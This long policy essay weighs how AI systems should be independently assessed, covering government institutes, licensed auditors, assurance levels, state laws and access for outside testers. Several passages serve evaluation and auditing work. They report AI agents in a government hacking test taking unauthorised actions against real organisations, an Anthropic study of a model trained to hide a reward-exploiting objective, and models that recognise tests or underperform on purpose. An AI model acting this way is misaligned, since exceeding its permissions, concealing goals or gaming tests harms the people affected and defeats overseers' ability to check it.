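The American centre is the best recent evidence against relying on government. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months and that the head of the centre's parent agency became acting director.

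In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments. That month Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to two White House officials about reports of the order (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). Two former government officials told the Associated Press, in the story carried by ABC News, that by November officials had asked the centre to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House would alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the centre more attention and money.

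The US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. The centre seems to have tested the Anthropic models days before the decision, but according to Transformer its findings had little influence. So a government can stop a deployment without paying much attention to its own assessors.

Defenders of public assessment can reply that this is an argument for better institutions. Congress could establish the centre in law, as Obernolte's bill would, and could give its director a fixed term and require it to publish. Such protections help, but a determined administration can still weaken an established regulator. The health department announced 3,500 job cuts at the FDA in March 2025. Two months later, President Trump ordered the nuclear regulator to reduce its reactor safety committee to the legal minimum.

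AISI has had a better record, but it too sits inside a government department, which is responsible for promoting AI as well as testing it. The package that gave AISI its extra £120 million also included a new biosecurity laboratory, which will receive up to £200 million in credits for using models from OpenAI and Anthropic, two companies that AISI assesses. This gives the British government another reason to stay on good terms with them, though the credits are not payments to AISI.

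### Accidents during government tests

Government testers can also cause harm. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a test of AI agents' hacking ability. The agents had internet access, and some of their safety filters were off. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

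AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and published an account a week later. It then paused its riskiest cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) explains that by October AISI had restricted internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and changed how it designed them, and was able to resume most of its work. The failure was serious, but a private tester could also have had it. AISI's prompt disclosure counts in its favour, since a company worried about losing customers would have had more reason to keep quiet.

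### Access by invitation

AISI can test unreleased models because developers let it. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that a government spokesperson told the House of Lords in June 2026 that the institute had early access because developers respected it. In November, Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluation by AISI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). These were requests, and a company that expected a bad result could refuse. AISI therefore depends on developers' consent, much as METR does at Anthropic, though a company might find it more awkward to refuse a government.

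Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information about a general-purpose AI model, require access to evaluate it, and fine a company that refuses up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to restrict or withdraw the model. Burnham's four proposed guardrails for an international agreement include checks by independent experts, but he has not yet proposed a similar British law.

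Regulators cannot always impose a requirement, even when the public need is clear. In March 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency told states to include cybersecurity in their regular inspections of water systems. Three states challenged this in court, and two water industry associations joined them. One of the associations, the NRWA, later became a partner in the volunteer programme at small utilities. The challengers argued that the agency had exceeded its authority and that small systems could not afford the work. A court suspended the requirement in July, and the agency withdrew it in October.

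## The case for licensed and paid assessors

Supporters of licensed assessors want governments to set the rules for AI and licensed assessors to do the testing. Finance has a similar arrangement, in which public authorities set the rules and private auditors examine companies' books and sign an opinion that investors rely on.

People who test models all year learn which faults recur. They can reuse a test at the next company, and warn one developer about a problem that another has already solved. A contract can oblige them to return whenever a developer updates its model, which few academics or volunteers could promise. Professional assessors can also secure their computers and bind their staff to secrecy, and they have good reason to, because they would lose clients if information leaked. Companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, prospective buyers and penetration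 testers, whom they pay to try to break into their networks. A licensed assessor that does careless work can lose its licence or face a lawsuit.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that private assessors carry out most assessments under public supervision. Governments would set minimum standards for assessors' competence and independence, and punish those who are negligent. The paper argues that governments struggle to keep enough experts and to adapt to new kinds of model, and that dividing oversight among several bodies prevents any one of them from controlling it. The White House showed the risk of such control when its order stopped the US centre from publishing its assessments.

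Financial auditing also provides warnings. Auditors failed to stop the frauds at Enron and Wirecard. Brundage and colleagues warn of the danger when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. There are only a few leading AI companies, so their auditors could easily end up in that position. The public also tends to believe that an audit rules out fraud, when auditors promise much less.

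### What an audit would cover

"Frontier AI" here means general-purpose AI whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. Auditors would check a developer's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and good industry practice. They would look at four kinds of risk:

- deliberate misuse, for instance to carry out cyberattacks or make weapons
- unintended behaviour, such as an AI agent permanently deleting important files
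- theft of models or data, or tampering with them
- harm that develops as people interact with AI, such as emotional dependence or encouragement of self-harm

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and decision-making, because a correct finding about one model can still mislead. A company's main product may be well controlled while an internal tool with wider permissions is not. The developer may loosen a filter or give the model a new tool after the audit. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm as part of an agent that takes many steps on its own. If thieves copy the model, they can run it without the safeguards that the auditors tested.

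An audit's conclusions should lapse when the facts behind them change. Auditors would review slow-changing matters such as governance once or twice a year, and return after a major release or a serious incident. Software would monitor the product for changes between visits.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

The proposal grades audits by how much confidence they justify, using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

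| Level | Time | What the auditor gets | What the audit could justify | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system to test, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents; a few interviews | "We found no evidence in three weeks that this system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks" | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
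| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial access to models' internals; samples of training logs; decision records; interviews across the company | "We reproduced the company's tests, and it followed its own release rules" | Problems in areas not sampled; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; power to examine any system or decision; continuous monitoring | "The company has trained no undisclosed model above an agreed size" | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion among several parties |
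| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several independent teams; surprise inspections; checks on the hardware | "The company kept to the agreed limits, even if it was trying to cheat" | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

The example conclusions are paraphrases. An auditor at AAL-1, the lowest level, takes most of what the company says on trust, while an auditor at AAL-2 relies mainly on direct evidence. Only the two highest levels are meant to catch a company that deliberately deceives its auditors, and neither is feasible yet. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The highest levels might cost several million dollars a year.

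In a December 2025 survey of the field, AAL-1 was the highest level anyone had reached. Most outside evaluators had only the same access as ordinary users. The embedded assessments that began in autumn 2026 have some features of AAL-2, such as interviews with staff, and METR's team at Anthropic probably comes closest to that level. It is too early to say whether any of these assessors will gather enough evidence of their own to reach AAL-2.

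An AAL-1 audit alone provides little reassurance for a critical deployment. A hospital that plans to rely on a model for years learns little from a few weeks of testing on a version the developer may soon replace.

### METR's review of Anthropic's February report

METR is known for estimating the length of software tasks that AI models can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. It also reviews developers' safety arguments. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a pilot study of the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Few academic or volunteer groups could get four competitors to take part in such a study.

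In March METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's report on whether its Claude Opus 4.6 model might commit sabotage. METR then reviewed part of a broader risk report from February, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 or a less capable Anthropic model causing a catastrophe by automating research. The worry is that AI able to do research by itself could greatly speed up AI development or dangerous work in other fields.

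Opus 4.6 did too well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work for the results to be conclusive, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists what Anthropic shared with METR: the survey questions, an internal review of the report, and some results from monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up research. METR also drew on material from its earlier review, including answers to more than two dozen questions and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of the sabotage report. A small METR team could discuss the new material with Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel.

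METR's main objections were to the survey. The lowest answer employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 1 percent would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at 45 percent. The title and wording presented the survey as a way to rule out a dangerous capability, which might have encouraged reassuring answers. Anthropic also contacted five employees who had at first given a different answer to clarify what they meant. METR thought such conversations could push people towards playing down the risk, though it had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone.

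METR also disputed the reasoning. Showing that a model cannot fully automate research is not enough, because AI could speed up research enormously while people still chose its direction. Anthropic had assumed, without explicitly arguing for it, that AI research could serve as an early warning for other fields. METR thought the assumption was probably right but did not investigate it deeply, because it lacked expertise in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity.

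METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It based this partly on its own tests and partly on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of the model automating research in a dangerous field. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original report.

On 27 April, seven weeks after starting, METR sent Anthropic two versions of its review. In the original, METR criticised Anthropic for writing that none of the survey participants believed the model met the threshold, because one of them had never directly answered the question. METR also objected that the report left out the word "modest" when describing the software improvements. It expected Anthropic to correct both points, so it dropped those objections from the updated review. The corrections would make the report's description of the survey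 more accurate without making the survey better evidence. METR's other objections and overall verdict stayed the same.

An outsider without access could not have done this useful work, because the report only summarized the survey. But METR saw only summaries of Anthropic's conversations with the five employees, and had to trust that those summaries were accurate. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, though it did not do so or remove anything from the review. METR wanted future agreements to omit the veto, and its later agreement for embedded access did. The review also came too late to influence the model's release.

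Reviews like this depended on somebody asking for them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) pointed out that the trust with the power to request an external review had not requested one by the time Anthropic published its next risk report in August. METR did review that report's section on automated research, but Anthropic did not have to take part.

### Which laws require an assessment?

In the United States, several states passed laws on AI assessors in 2026. Only the Illinois law requires developers to have an audit.

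| Law or bill | Status | Is assessment compulsory? | Who designates assessors? | What does it cover? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed in July 2026 | Yes, every year from 2028, for large frontier developers | Nobody; the developer chooses | The developer's compliance and internal controls |
| California SB 813 | Signed in September 2026 | No | The state's Government Operations Agency | AI models and systems |
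| California AB 1405 | Signed in September 2026 | No, but auditors must register from 2029 | The same agency keeps the register | Certain audits of AI |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Passed in May 2026 | No | The Department of Consumer Protection, for up to five IVOs | AI systems |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July 2026 | It would be, for the largest developers | The Commerce Department | Frontier developers' management of catastrophic risk |

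Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk. An auditor checks whether they have followed it and complied with related rules, but is not required to test a model. The auditor must show competence, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the payment cannot depend on the result. A developer that fails to have the audit done faces a penalty of up to $1 million, rising to $3 million for later violations (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*), which is small for a company of that size.

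California's main law creates a status for independent verification organizations (IVOs), and the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to decide what an IVO must show. ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* names Fathom as the bill's sponsor. The bill's text explicitly does not require anyone to hire an IVO. Companies may still want an audit because a court can consider one if somebody sues over harm from an AI system, though it does not settle the case.

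From 2029, AB 1405 will bar anyone from offering, selling or conducting a covered AI audit in California without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registered auditors pay an annual fee and may not seek a job with a company while they are auditing it. The companion law, SB 813, defines a covered audit as one that checks the controls a company needs to comply with state law.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that the IVOs chosen for Connecticut's pilot will assess AI systems against standards that the state sets, and that companies that pass can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases. Virginia has ordered a study of whether IVOs would be useful, and an Ohio bill would create a voluntary licence.

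The federal bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), also called the FRONTIER AI Act, goes furthest. BillTrack50 describes two duties. Large frontier developers would need a yearly independent audit of whether they follow their own safety plans. Very large ones would also need continuing assessments by licensed IVOs of whether those plans reduce catastrophic risk enough. Kalkar and colleagues say these assessments would take place every six months. An under secretary of commerce would license and oversee the IVOs, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), one of the sponsors. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, but shows no action since the House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

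These measures provide only some of the accountability that supporters of licensed assessors promise. California can remove a bad auditor from its register and refer the case to the attorney general. An earlier federal discussion draft from June 2026 would have protected licensed IVOs from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct. That protection would encourage organisations to enter a new and risky business, but nobody could sue an assessor for carelessly approving a dangerous model.

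### What these laws leave out

Kalkar and colleagues argue that most of these measures focus on the wrong companies and too narrow a range of risks. The measures cover companies that build the most advanced models, and usually address catastrophic risks. In Illinois, a catastrophe is a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. It must also involve a frontier model helping to create a weapon of mass destruction, acting without meaningful human oversight in ways that amount to a cyberattack or serious crime, or escaping control.

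A hospital's sepsis alarm would fall outside this law. Epic's alarm is not a frontier model, and failing to detect sick patients is not on the law's list. Even if a faulty alarm contributed to one death at each of 60 hospitals, no single incident would have more than 50 victims.

Kalkar and colleagues want IVOs to assess particular uses of AI. An IVO's findings would name the software version, the users, the permitted uses and the people responsible for decisions, and would not automatically apply anywhere else. The same model might need an independent assessment for screening job applicants but not for drafting emails. They think a developer's own testing or existing regulation is sometimes enough. They cite a survey by Smith, McKenzie and Jones in which respondents found IVOs most useful where harm could be severe or hard to reverse, or where existing oversight was too weak. Many critical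 systems could cause severe or hard-to-reverse harm.

The authors have a stake in this argument, because they work for organisations that evaluate AI, including Humane Intelligence, which helped report on the 2023 chatbot contest. They describe the laws mostly accurately, but are somewhat less accurate about California's SB 813, which they classify as mainly about models. Its text refers to "an AI system or model in operation", so California could write criteria that suit a university or company that wants to assess hospital alarms. Connecticut's pilot is also about systems.

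Brundage and colleagues had largely anticipated the criticism. They focused on developers because when a developer fixes a fault, the fix applies to many products at once. They also argue that nobody can fully trust an audit of a product if the model inside it has never been audited. They accept that high-risk settings need their own assessments and sector-specific rules.

This is a good answer for a hospital chatbot built on a frontier model, because the model's developer can fix a weakness that no hospital could find or repair, and one audit can serve thousands of customers. It does not help with a sepsis alarm that doesn't use a frontier model. Brundage and colleagues also leave out self-driving cars, which are not general-purpose AI. They want sector-specific checks to cover such systems, but none of the five measures requires anyone to check those systems.

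### A shared outlook among assessors

Kalkar and colleagues cite Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva, who found "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and the staff of frontier companies. The two groups often share professional networks and have similar ideas about which risks matter. A financially independent assessor can therefore still overlook the same things as the developer.

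*Frontier AI Auditing* shows how small the field is. Its 48 authors include people from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which now have assessors inside AI companies, and from Fathom, which sponsored California's law. They also include academics from Oxford, Cambridge and Stanford, so replacing professional assessors with university ones might not bring a different outlook.

METR's review suggests that a shared outlook does not prevent criticism, since METR told Anthropic that the company's main evidence was weak. But both organisations agreed that automated research was a risk worth examining, and the review dealt with how well Anthropic had assessed it. Someone from a hospital or a water utility might have asked about different risks.

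Brundage and colleagues say that many experts own shares in AI companies, and that excluding them all could leave too few people to do audits. They would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit and require everyone else on the audit to disclose theirs. People who had recently left an AI company could do narrow technical tasks for an audit but not lead it.

These rules deal mainly with money and jobs. Kalkar and colleagues would also require teams to have different kinds of expertise, including knowledge of the place where people use the system. A team assessing a sepsis alarm would probably need a nurse. They would also borrow a method from forensic science, where laboratories sometimes slip test cases with known answers into routine work to see how examiners perform when they don't know they are being tested. An oversight body could give AI assessors a system with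 a planted fault of a kind that developers tend to overlook. If most assessors missed it, that would be evidence of a shared blind spot.

### Could universities and volunteers qualify?

California's law explicitly allows academic institutions and nonprofits to be AI auditors, so a university could apply to become an IVO. A volunteer body might qualify as well, since an IVO can have experts on its staff or engage them in some other way. But applicants must set out their methods, and the state can remove an IVO that keeps poor records, fails to protect its computers or has conflicts of interest that impair its independence. An informal group of part-time volunteers would struggle to meet these requirements.

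The ban on unregistered audits covers conducting an audit as well as selling one, so an unpaid group that checked a company's compliance with California law would probably have to register and pay the fee. An academic study of an alarm's accuracy, like those from Michigan, probably would not count as a covered audit.

Illinois does not specify what kind of organisation an auditor must be, and it permits payment but does not require it. A group made up only of volunteers would probably still be excluded, because the auditor must have experience of employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models. A university with a research team in this field could meet that condition and do the audit for free, but it might be disqualified if its endowment owned shares in the developer. The developer may also insist that auditors read documents on its premises and take no notes, which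 would be hard to fit around a day job.

The amount of work is another obstacle. If an AAL-1 audit cost $300,000 and all of that went on labour at $200 an hour, the audit would take 1,500 hours. Thirty volunteers could each give 50 hours, but somebody would have to organise them, and they would have to do it again the next year.

Universities and volunteers could more easily contribute to an audit than lead one. Brundage and colleagues expect a lead auditor to bring in specialists, including from research institutions and civil society. Kalkar and colleagues also propose that academic laboratories check whether assessors' methods measure what they are supposed to, which suits researchers who need to publish. For example, a retired intensive-care nurse could spend two days advising an IVO on how ward staff respond to alerts, while the IVO kept the records, protected the data and signed the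 report.

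## How much outsiders must be allowed to see

Academics and volunteers can do much of the work without anyone's permission if an AI system's dangerous faults can be found just by using it. But if assessors need the model's internals, the training records or long conversations with a company's staff, only the few whom a developer or government lets in can do the work. Past reviews have relied on different kinds of access. The Michigan researchers used the hospital's own data to expose the weaknesses of Epic's alarm, while California's reviewers relied on source code to explain why the voting machines' security failed.

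### Levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things a developer can limit: access to the model, information about it, and time. It describes two kinds of model access deeper than black-box access. An assessor with grey-box access sees part of what happens inside the model and may be able to fine-tune it (train it further on chosen examples). White-box access exposes the rest, including the activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it runs.

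| What the assessor gets | A safety question it can help answer |
|---|---|
| The public product | Does a chatbot recommend a dangerous dose of a drug? |
| An unreleased model with its safety filters off | Could the model help someone attack a water plant if the filters failed? |
| Grey-box access | Could a customer undo the model's safety training by fine-tuning it? |
| White-box access | Is the model deliberately doing badly on the test? |
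| Training records | Had the model already seen the test questions? |
| Internal documents and staff interviews | Did managers know about a fault before release, and what did they do about it? |

Deeper access can also save a lot of time. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next word before it picks one. If it would give a harmful one-word answer once in 10,000 tries, a black-box tester would have to repeat the question about 30,000 times to have a 95 percent chance of seeing that answer. A grey-box tester who can see the probabilities needs to ask only once.

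Charnock and colleagues combine access, information and time into three levels. AL1 is black-box access with basic information, such as the developer's standing instructions to the model, and they think it suits minor updates. AL2 is grey-box access with more detail about the company's own tests, for models that are much more capable than their predecessors. AL3 is white-box access with full internal test reports, for when the decision to release a model depends on the assessment. All three allow at least 20 business days, which is appropriate for most model evaluations under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

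Charnock and colleagues think developers could offer AL2 now. In January 2026 they wrote that outsiders had not yet tried white-box testing on a closed model, though Goodfire's embedded work at OpenAI may since have changed that. They also warn that one kind of access cannot always replace another. For example, a model might have a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular input. A black-box tester might never type that input, however much the developer had disclosed about the training data.

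### Four teams and a hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Anthropic tested the value of deeper access by planting a fault in a model and asking other people to find it. Developers often train a model using a second one, called a reward model, which scores its answers. The researchers wrote documents describing invented flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They trained a model on these documents and then rewarded it for exploiting some of the flaws. It then exploited others that it had not been rewarded for, so it had apparently learned a general goal of getting high scores from the reward model. The researchers also trained it not to admit to this goal.

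Four teams then looked for anything worrying about the model, without knowing what the researchers had done. Three teams could examine the model's internals and search its training data, and all three found the hidden objective. Their methods included trick questions, searches of the training documents, and a technique that breaks the model's activations down into recognisable concepts. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not find the objective.

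The result fits the case for deeper access, but four teams are very few. Even if access made no difference, there was a one-in-four chance that the one team that failed would be the team with the least access. The successful teams had both the internals and the training data, so the result does not show which mattered more. The search was also easier than a real one because the training data contained documents that described the flaws, and no such documents would exist for a fault that a developer created by accident.

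### Days instead of weeks

Most outside testers work under much worse conditions than the three successful teams. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers said they were getting days instead of weeks with a model before its release. Researchers often share a single interface with a cap on requests, which they quickly reach. If the cap were 1,000 questions a day, the 30,000 questions in the earlier example would take a month, and longer if several groups shared the allowance.

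These complaints are consistent with the published record. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had only a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Testers who have three weeks or less can usually run tests they already have, but don't have time to design new ones or repeat those that failed.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributed the problem to companies giving access voluntarily. "You have to stay on their good side," he told Axios. This also affects academics and volunteers who need more than the public product.

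More time just before release would not be enough for some risks. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argued that a capable model with bad aims could do harm during training or internal testing, before any outsider had seen it. Chan pointed out that models increasingly detect when someone is testing them, so their behaviour in a test is a poor guide to what they will do elsewhere.

Some of these problems would remain even with unlimited access. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to make results meaningful outside the test setting. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said results vary more as testers move from a single model to a whole system or several AI agents working together. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is a fair warning against judging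 assessors by how much access a company has given them.

### The AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions

Assessors have tried to agree on the least they should accept. According to Transluce's *Governance*, that organisation founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside assessors, which published a standard called AEF-1 in December 2025. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, summarise its main conditions:

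- enough technical access for the question under study, which means at least the freedom to ask the model anything and ideally a view of its internals
- enough computing power to explore and to repeat tests
- enough time for a thorough assessment
- control over what to examine, how to examine it and how to present the results
- openness about the methods

Charnock and colleagues explain that AEF-1 also recommends that assessors see relevant information about the training data, the company's own test results and any weaknesses it already knows about. If customers can fine-tune the model, assessors should also be able to.

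The minimum for technical access is fairly low. An ordinary account would give a university group enough access to test whether a hospital chatbot gives dangerous advice, although the group might still lack the computing power or the time. An assessor would need much more access to find out whether a model was hiding its abilities.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticizes the standard's rules on conflicts of interest because their check on employment misses people who recently left an AI company, used to consult for one or are waiting for a job offer. The standard requires an assessor to disclose that a competitor owns part of it, but does not expressly forbid the competitor from controlling the assessor. Bak-Coleman also says AEF-1 does not address the fear of losing future access, the pressure Chan described. A checklist for a single assessment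 probably can't remove that fear, but a right to come back, set out in law or in a long contract, might.

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets stricter terms for embedded assessors. It says that AI companies should not own or govern these assessors or have other significant business with them, that no payment may depend on the findings, and that assessors should keep full editorial control. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) adds that the developer and assessor should agree on access rights before the review begins, so that the developer cannot cut off access when the assessor finds something worrying.

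### Designing a test and running it

Someone who writes a good test may still have no control over how it runs. Adan and colleagues distinguish "design authority", the power to decide what to test and how to score it, from "infrastructure authority", control of what a test needs, such as computing power, data, money and access to the model. They examined who had each kind of authority in twelve projects from 2022 to 2025 that evaluated AI in African settings.

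| Who designed the evaluation | Who controlled what it ran on | Projects | Independence of the African participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders, or outsiders with some African input | Outsiders | 4 | None or minimal in two; not assessed in two |
| African groups | Outsiders, or the project ran no models | 5 | Partial in three; two were critiques or reviews |
| African groups | African groups, wholly or partly | 3 | High in two; partial in one |

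Masakhane, an African research community, designed the Uhura benchmark and ran it on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through the companies' commercial interfaces, partly with free credits from OpenAI. Masakhane controlled the questions and could publish the results, but the companies controlled its access to the models. In a Spanish-led study of fetal ultrasound scans, hospitals in five African countries supplied images but did not design the evaluation or analyse the results. The study ran on one consumer-grade graphics card, so hardware costs did not keep the hospitals from doing that work.

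The two projects with high independence were modest. Sunbird AI in Uganda studied speech recognition using about 20 hours of processor time, paid for by a foundation. Without outside funding, a South African team built a test of how well models judge the sentiment of a text, using university hardware, some rented computing and volunteers who labelled the data. This is encouraging for academics and volunteers, but neither project had to examine a company's secret model. None of the twelve projects recorded access to a closed model's internals or to an unreleased version.

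Adan and colleagues acknowledge that part of the pattern follows from their definitions, since they count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. The cases also show that control over design alone never produced more than partial independence. The sample is small and includes only projects with enough public documentation.

Poverty doesn't fully explain the pattern, because wealthy governments divide the work in a similar way. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) lists nine countries and the European Union as members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Adan and colleagues examined the roles of the members' AI institutes in three joint exercises in 2024 and 2025. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya wrote new tasks about fraud and phishing for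 the 2025 exercise on AI agents, but the lead institute ran and scored them with its own tools. The reports contain no evidence that either Kenya or Canada ran a model in any of the exercises. Either country may have preferred the role it had, but the documents cannot show whether it did.

This division of work can affect accuracy as well as fairness. In the exercise on agents, the automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's researchers were among those best placed to notice mistakes in Kiswahili, but they had no control over the scoring tools.

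A similar problem could arise with a sepsis alarm. A retired nurse might write an excellent set of difficult cases for the vendor to run. If the vendor reports only a total, the nurse cannot tell whether the vendor left out cases the alarm got wrong. The nurse would need the result for every case, and preferably a way to rerun some of them.

### Testing without an invitation

Researchers can test public AI products without a company's invitation, but they take some risk. *Safeguarding third party AI research*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, reviews the policies of seven large AI companies. Testers need accounts, which a company can restrict, and many companies block the kinds of request that testers have to make. At first, a tester who asks a chatbot how to sabotage a pump looks just like someone who wants to do it.

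In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues asked companies to make two promises to people who test in good faith and follow disclosure rules. A legal safe harbour would protect these testers from lawsuits, and a technical one would protect them from losing their accounts. Many speakers at an October 2024 workshop, summarised in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), supported the idea. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said the law needed to explicitly cover research on problems such as bias and harmful answers, because existing protections deal with software security.

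Companies have adopted parts of this. Anthropic and OpenAI have paid bounties, mostly to testers they selected, for getting past particular safeguards. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other companies, published a standard promise to permit good-faith AI research, which any company can adopt. But in September 2026 *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* still listed safe harbour as something agreements should contain. Such an agreement protects only the assessors who sign it, so a volunteer with an ordinary account still depends largely on the company's restraint.

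A safe harbour for testing a working water plant would have to be much narrower than one for a chatbot. A tester who tricks the plant's controller into changing the chlorine dose could poison a town without meaning to, whereas getting a bad answer from a chatbot on one's own computer probably hurts nobody. Testers of the plant should therefore need the operator's permission and a copy of the system that is not connected to the pumps.

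### Security concerns and remedies

Companies have real reasons to limit access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) gives the example of LLaMA, a model that Meta shared with approved researchers in February 2023. The complete model soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, and a company can't recall a model once people have copied it.

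The framework comes from RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, and draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. It rates how much each kind of access adds to risks such as theft of the model or removal of its safety controls. The ability to change a model's internals adds the most risk. Asking questions and seeing test results carry the least risk overall, but someone who asks enough questions can use the answers to train a partial copy of the model. Stolen passwords and forgotten accounts increase the danger at every level of access. Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative and say some of the threats are hypothetical. Google, which has an interest in how much it must share, supported the project.

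Many of the remedies are ordinary security measures:

- Assessors can study internals through a controlled interface, so that the model never leaves the developer's servers.
- Logins can expire automatically at the end of the review.
- The developer can check assessors' backgrounds and log what they do.
- Assessors can read the most sensitive documents in a supervised room.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that a developer with too much power over assessors' access, notes or records could undermine their independence. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) that assessors also have secrets to protect. A developer that can see every test question might train its next model to pass the test. A secure enclave, which is a protected part of a computer, could let an assessor run a private test on a developer's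 private model without either side seeing the other's material. Charnock and colleagues think such tools still need to become more efficient and easier to use before companies can rely on them widely.

A university with a secure data centre could probably meet most of these conditions, but Open Philanthropy expects rising security requirements to make access harder for outside evaluators generally.

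Another remedy is to let a public authority decide who gets access. The EU's Digital Services Act does this for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Since October 2025, researchers have been able to ask a national regulator for access to a platform's non-public data to study serious risks to society. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can protect the data, and publish their results free of charge. If the regulator approves, the platform must provide access, although it can ask for changes to the request to protect security or trade secrets.

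The scheme does not cover a hospital's sepsis alarm, but a health regulator could run a similar scheme that does. University teams would then no longer depend on a vendor's goodwill. Most volunteers would still need a university or another research organisation to take them on.

The EU plans even deeper access for its own evaluations of general-purpose models. According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, draft rules would let the European Commission ask for a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the computers that run it and every level of access that the developer's employees have.

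### Operators' logs and incident records

For an AI system already in use, the operator often has the missing evidence, although much of the debate about access concerns developers. Epic said its customers could see the sepsis model's full formula, but an assessor would need information from the hospital to learn whether nurses opened the alerts.

To assess the alarm on the ward, an outsider would need a log of each patient's scores, the software version and threshold at the time, when each alert went out, who received it, when they opened it and what they did next. If the alarm catches 60 percent of sepsis cases but staff open only half of those alerts in time, it can help at most 30 percent of the patients who develop sepsis. White-box access to the model would not show whether staff opened the alerts in time.

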